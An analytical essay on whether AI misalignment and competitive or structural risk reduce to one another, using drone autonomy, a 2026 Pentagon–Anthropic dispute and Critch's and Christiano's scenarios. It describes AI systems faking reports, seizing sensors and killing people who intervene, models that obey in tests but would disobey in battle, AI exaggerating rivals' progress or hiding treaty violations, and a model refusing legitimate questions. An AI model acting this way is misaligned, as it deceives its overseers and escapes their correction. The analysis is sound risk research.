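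Admitting evaluators hurts a company much less than falling months behind. So far, developers have been willing to take precautions alone when the disadvantage was small, and have asked for agreements before taking those that would set them back further. A much better test of whether they give up safety to keep up would be a company that found a serious fault in its best model, needed a year to correct it and had a careless rival only a month behind.

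### Jamming and autonomous weapons

Armed forces often have more to lose than companies, so their commanders have more reason to accept a risky system.

A remotely piloted drone sends video to its operator and receives commands by radio. An enemy can cut this link by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies, and Russia and Ukraine have both jammed each other's drones on a large scale. Armed forces can get around jamming by connecting the drone to its operator with a long fibre-optic cable, or by giving it software that can finish the attack without the operator.

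Suppose an army sends 100 remotely piloted drones into a jammed area and 30 hit their targets. If it sends 100 drones that steer themselves over the last kilometre, 60 hit. The army will probably buy more of the self-steering drones. If the enemy then jams the link further from the target, the army has a reason to automate more of the flight. Eventually the drone may have to find and choose the target itself. One army can't remove this pressure to automate by giving up autonomy, because the enemy would continue jamming. Controlling drones by cable would reduce the pressure if as many got through, but cables limit how far a drone can fly.

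More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more misalignment. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person's involvement, while alignment is whether it does what people intended. A drone that loses its radio link and still hits the tank its operator had selected is autonomous and aligned. The flattering version of GPT-4o was misaligned, even though it mostly just answered messages.

Autonomy makes misalignment harder to notice and correct. Jamming cuts off a drone's video as well as its commands, so the army learns less about what the drone hit. If the army judges drones by the number of explosions near enemy positions, it might keep buying software that often attacks decoys or civilian lorries. Like the board that stops reviewing its automated chief executive, the army would lose the chance to correct the software just as the software began making more of the decisions.

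Even so, this drone isn't self-interested. It destroys itself when it succeeds, and people choose the software for the next one, so they keep the control over copying that Lo and Zhao consider so important. Jamming favours weapons that work without an operator, regardless of their other traits.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 showed more directly what one military buyer wants from AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow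 all lawful uses of Claude.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. It also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore largely about who should decide how Claude could be used.

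On 24 February, the day Anthropic's weaker policy on pausing took effect, its executives met Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense. He told them that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and gave them until 27 February to agree. They refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours.

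The courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that Hegseth had misused a law about sabotage by adversaries. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law covers risks from "any person", so the government didn't have to show that Anthropic was hostile. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

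On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had still not decided two days later, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts.

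Anthropic kept these two limits even though its competitors were willing to supply the Pentagon without them, so its restraint did not depend on what its rivals did. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports the company's claim that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. But the article also says that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, so it clearly survived the loss of one powerful customer. A long pause would have affected all of its customers, which may be why Anthropic was prepared to keep these limits alone but not to pause alone. A weapons maker that sold only to the Pentagon would have had much less choice.

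### Obedience and refusal

The Pentagon's main complaint was that Claude or Anthropic might refuse an order. Steptoe notes that the appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had worked with the agency to correct the problem. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that a similar refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. According to Mondaq, the majority also held that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivering it.

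A buyer with these worries will prefer obedient AI. A commander would find an AI that protected itself or pursued its own aims even less acceptable than one that refused a request on principle. If suppliers train models to refuse less, the models become more aligned with the armed forces that use them. They may also become less aligned with developers who wanted limits, and more dangerous to people a government wants to watch or attack. These harms are serious, but they come from AI that does what its user wants.

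The dispute is weaker evidence about competition between countries. A government with no military rivals might also object to a supplier that could veto its decisions, and Trump and Hegseth both presented the issue as a question of who commands the armed forces. Competition between suppliers played a clearer part, because Hegseth could do without Anthropic when others were ready to replace it.

Hendrycks's worry about leaders who knowingly risk losing control of AI to avoid defeat is harder to test. In this case, American leaders were trying to gain control from a company. They were also prepared to overrule a developer's warning that its model wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. An army that did this under pressure from an enemy could end up with weapons that make more mistakes, even if it didn't prefer weapons that serve their own interests.

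Buying AI that obeys in tests also doesn't guarantee that it will obey in battle, because open refusal is the easiest kind of disobedience to notice. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test how a new Claude model responds to realistic prompts before the Pentagon approves it. Suppose they test 100 systems, of which 20 openly refuse some orders and another 2 obey during testing but would disobey in battle. If the Pentagon rejects the 20 that refuse, the 2 that would disobey in battle remain, and their share of the systems rises from 2% to 2.5%.

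## Can one source of risk be reduced to the other?

In the Pentagon example, 2 systems out of 100 obeyed during testing but would disobey in battle. The Pentagon didn't make them misaligned, but by rejecting the systems that openly refused, it raised their share among those that remained. If one of them later caused a disaster, an engineer could blame the system, and an economist could blame the way the Pentagon chose it. Each might add that the other's explanation is a version of their own.

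To say this is to claim a reduction, meaning that one category of risk is nothing over and above another. The claim can mean three things:

- **By definition:** every catastrophe of one kind also belongs to the other kind. For example, every structural catastrophe contains a misaligned AI system.
- **By cause:** one problem produces the other. For example, competition produces misaligned AI.
- **By remedy:** solving one problem removes the danger from both.

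Each claim can also run in the opposite direction, and evidence for one of them may say little about the rest.

### Reduction by definition

Kosoy and Christiano objected that the systems in the production web scenario were misaligned, and they were probably right about that scenario. But structural risk reduces to misalignment by definition only if every structural catastrophe involves a misaligned system. A war between two countries whose AI systems faithfully serve their governments is a counterexample. Calling those systems misaligned because they harm humanity would only broaden the meaning of the word.

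Reducing misalignment to structure has a similar problem. Hendrycks's imaginary company OpenMind has no serious rivals, but it could still release a system whose goals its researchers had misunderstood. The resulting disaster would not be structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because changing one agent, OpenMind, could have prevented it. The lack of a regulator to check the company's work could also be called a structural cause, but someone who looks far enough back can nearly always find a cause of that sort.

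Even if every structural catastrophe involved a misaligned system, competition could still have caused the misalignment. Imagine 100 disasters, each involving a misaligned AI. In 80 of them, the developers skipped a test that would have led them to fix the fault, because a rival was about to release a product. In the other 20, no test would have found the fault. Without competition, 80 of these disasters would not have happened, even though all 100 involved misalignment.

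People who blame competition can make the same mistake. All the leading AI companies have rivals, so almost any disaster they cause will happen while they are competing, including the 20 in which competition made no difference.

### Two stories with the same ending

Soon after Critch published the production web, Christiano published a similar story that he had written a few months earlier. He presented it as an outer alignment failure, another name for goal misspecification.

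In the story, AI systems take over factories, construction, investment and weapons design. People can no longer follow the work, so they judge it by results, such as whether shareholders get paid and whether cities stay safe in war games. Some systems cheat. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory conspires with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because false reports make everything there look fine.

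People respond sensibly by penalising every fraud they discover, installing more cameras and auditing the auditors. The systems learn to avoid anything that people might later recognise as a problem. Many people are frightened and could still shut down the new factories, but a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant. Eventually the systems seize the sensors and data centres, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The reports show only good news and never mention these attacks.

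Christiano said that every machine in this story is misaligned. Each one tries to produce results that people will judge good in hindsight, and together they succeed. The story does not involve helpful AIs that fail because of how they interact.

| | Critch's story | Christiano's story |
|---|---|---|
| Why people hand over control | Slower companies lose business | Slower countries lose military power |
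| What the systems pursue | Production | Results that look good to people |
| Why people don't stop them in time | Boards can't tell whether companies serve people or appease them | Sensors and audits report no trouble |
| What the writer emphasises | Failure to reach an agreement | Failure of alignment |

Each story also depends on the failure the other emphasises. The companies in Critch's story have opaque objectives that don't match what their shareholders want, and the countries in Christiano's story keep going because neither will stop unless the other does.

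Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind made this point in a comment he drafted for his research digest, the *Alignment Newsletter*. He wrote that both failures make the stories much more plausible, and that he would no longer find the stories very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less serious. Critch agreed.

Christiano's replies to readers support Shah's reading. One reader asked why the people in the story don't use AI negotiators to arrange an international halt until they understand the technology better. Christiano didn't think this was infeasible and said it might be the easiest way to avoid the disaster, although it wasn't the remedy he was most focused on. In another reply, he listed several things that could have prevented the disaster, including aligned systems, deals made in advance, wiser managers and a competent world government. He said his story didn't single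 out the lack of any one of them as the cause.

These are opinions about two invented stories, whose writers chose the details. A real catastrophe might result from only one of the failures, as in the war between loyal systems or OpenMind's mistake. But the stories show that two people can describe much the same disaster, one as a failure of alignment and the other as a failure of coordination, without either being wrong.

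### Reduction by cause

Competition causes some misalignment, because it can lead boards to cut reviews, but it doesn't explain loopholes that no reviewer could recognise.

Misaligned systems can also make competition worse, most simply by being cheaper. Shulman described a case in which one party releases rogue AI that outcompetes other systems because no resources go into aligning it. Careful companies then face a rival that will never agree to slow down. Christiano included such systems in his story but thought they would supply only a minority of the competitive pressure, with ordinary companies and countries supplying the rest.

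A misaligned system could also give bad advice about rivals. Suppose a government's AI has learned to seek more computing power and gets more whenever officials believe an enemy is catching up. It has a reason to exaggerate the enemy's progress. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, a leader cuts its precautions when its lead shrinks. With the earlier numbers, if the leader believed a false report that its lead was 0.1 when it was really 0.5, the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 80%, even though the race was no closer.

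Deception by AI systems can also make agreements harder to enforce. Suppose a country gains 10 units by breaking a limit on AI training and loses 50 if inspectors catch it. If inspectors catch 30% of violations, the expected loss is 15 units, which is more than the gain, so the country has a reason to comply. If AI systems hide half of the violations that inspectors would have caught, the expected loss falls to 7.5 units and the country benefits from cheating. The systems might even break the limit without the government's knowledge. In that case, a government that intends to comply can't promise that its AI will, so its rivals have less reason to sign.

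But misalignment can reduce competition. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them got onto the internet, and a series of such incidents preceded Amodei's call for the industry to coordinate its pace. A commenter on Critch's post thought it unrealistic to expect developers to release transformative AI after many worsening accidents, and compared that expectation to imagining that the United States and the Soviet Union had used nuclear weapons in every war where they offered a temporary advantage.

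Misalignment probably brings rivals together only if they can see it. If an AI agent attacks another company, everyone has a reason to negotiate. The systems in Christiano's story have learned not to cause visible trouble, so people lose both the warnings that might have persuaded them to stop and the inspections that a treaty would need.

### Dividing up the risk

If misalignment and competition make each other worse, the shares of the danger from AI that come from each may not add up to 100%.

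Suppose the chance of catastrophe depends on whether developers compete and whether alignment is hard. These numbers are invented:

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| No competition | 1% | 5% |
| Competition | 3% | 20% |

In a world with both problems, the risk is 20%. Removing competition would lower it by 15 points, to 5%, and removing hard alignment would lower it by 17 points, to 3%. These reductions add up to 32 points, but removing both problems would lower the risk by only 19.

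The basic risk is 1%. Competition alone adds 2 percentage points, and hard alignment alone adds 4. Another 13 points appear only when both problems are present, which brings the total to 20%. Solving either problem removes all 13. Someone who studies competition could truthfully attribute 75% of the risk to it, and an alignment researcher could truthfully attribute 85% to hard alignment, because both shares include the same 13 points.

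Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result, avoid the double counting. We start with neither problem, add them one at a time, and average over the two possible orders:

- Competition adds 2 points if we add it first and 15 if we add it second, for an average of 8.5.
- Hard alignment adds 4 points if we add it first and 17 if we add it second, for an average of 10.5.

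The two values add up to 19, as they should. Each includes half of the 13 shared points, so the difference between them depends only on how dangerous each problem would be alone (5% − 3% = 2 points).

In his exchange with Christiano, Critch wrote that if people are on track to survive, it will be mostly because of technical progress on bargaining, cooperation and governance. He suggested using the Shapley value to define "mostly because of". In a simple two-problem case like this one, he would be right only if competition with easy alignment were more dangerous than hard alignment without competition. I assumed the reverse in my numbers, and nobody has measured the real ones.

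Shapley values are also a poor guide to what someone should work on. If competition is certain to continue, making alignment easy reduces the risk by 17 points. If other people are certain to end the competition, it reduces the risk by only 4. The Shapley value of 10.5 is the right estimate only if there is a 50% chance that competition will end. Even then, a researcher would need to know how much progress they could make on each problem.

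Published estimates can double count in the same way. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, after allowing for the chance that alignment succeeds. He said this was a minority of the ways humanity falls short of its potential, and that there can't be many 20% losses before no potential is left.

That is true only if the losses don't overlap. Suppose the future becomes 20% worse only if ten things all go wrong. Fixing any one of them would prevent the whole loss, so ten researchers could each say that their own problem makes the future 20% worse, even though the total loss is 20%. We therefore can't infer from Christiano's estimate how much we could gain by reducing competition.

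Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI has the same limitation, because his fourth premise already allows for pressure from less careful developers. If someone else put the total risk from AI at 12%, we couldn't subtract Carlsmith's 5% and call the remaining 7% structural. Critch's estimates separate catastrophes by the number of powers involved, so we can't use them to work out how much of the danger from a race between cultures would remain if alignment were easy.

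### Reduction by remedy

Shulman expected good alignment to remove most of the risk. The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is more pessimistic. It argues that people could survive for a while if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligent AIs, but not indefinitely unless the AIs found ways to coordinate that no human has thought of.

A small yearly risk can support that conclusion. Suppose each government that controls such an AI has a 0.5% chance per year of starting a war that nobody survives. With 3 governments, the chance of such a war is about 14% over 10 years and 53% over 50 years. With 30 governments, it is about 78% over 10 years. These figures assume the yearly chance never falls, but aligned AI might lower it greatly by helping governments negotiate.

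In another discussion, a commenter gave the example of a treaty in the forecast *AI 2027*. Superintelligent AIs in the United States and China make the treaty, and a new AI has the overriding purpose of enforcing it. The commenter thought that this kind of coordination would be fairly easy once alignment was solved. Both governments would need very good alignment to be sure that the new AI would enforce the treaty. They would also have to want a treaty, which alignment can't guarantee. If a leader prefers a good chance of victory to a lasting peace, a loyal AI may help the leader fight.

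Coordination could remove the danger from misalignment if every country agreed not to build dangerous systems. The agreement would have to last until researchers knew how to align such systems, which might take decades, and people would have to know which systems were dangerous. Even developers who cooperated perfectly could test a system together and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

So completely solving either problem might remove most of the danger from both. In the invented table, solving one makes the other much less urgent.

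A partial solution to one risk can make a partial solution to the other more valuable. Suppose aligning a system costs a company 10% of its revenue, and the fine for skipping this work averages 4% of revenue, allowing for the chance of escaping it. A company that cares only about profit will skip the work. If researchers reduce the cost to 3%, the company will do the work as long as the fine is in place. Without the fine, it would still skip the work, so neither the research nor the fine is enough alone.

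Christiano and Critch nearly agreed on this question. Christiano argued that people in Critch's stories give up some alignment to get other things they want, so they would give up less if alignment were easier. Critch said the problem is a failure to cooperate on alignment, not cooperation itself, and that solving it takes skill at both cooperation and alignment.

### Why keep separate categories?

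The best reason to keep the two categories separate is that they call for different work by different people. Asbestos makes smoking more dangerous, but removing asbestos from a school and helping a teacher stop smoking are still different jobs. Similarly, finding hidden goals inside a model and negotiating a treaty take different skills, and someone who can do one may be unable to do the other.

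Shah guessed that technical researchers would do slightly more good by working on alignment than on coordination, but he thought this mattered less than which topic a person found more interesting. Critch said he mainly objected to a situation where almost everyone worried about extinction worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation. He wanted people to work on both, partly so more of them could find a useful role. Neither position requires the two risks to have separate causes.

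Separate categories do harm when people use them to decide that a problem belongs to someone else. If a board stops reviewing its automated chief executive, an alignment researcher may see a management failure, and a policy specialist may see a technical fault in the system. An investigator could avoid this by asking, for every incident, both what went wrong in the system and why people built it that way or kept using it.

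The 2018 Uber crash can be traced to the disabled braking and, in part, to the engineers' fear of looking bad beside competitors. It is still unclear how far competition contributed to the flattering version of GPT-4o. An investigator would need internal emails about the release date, or similar evidence beyond OpenAI's own account, before blaming competition.
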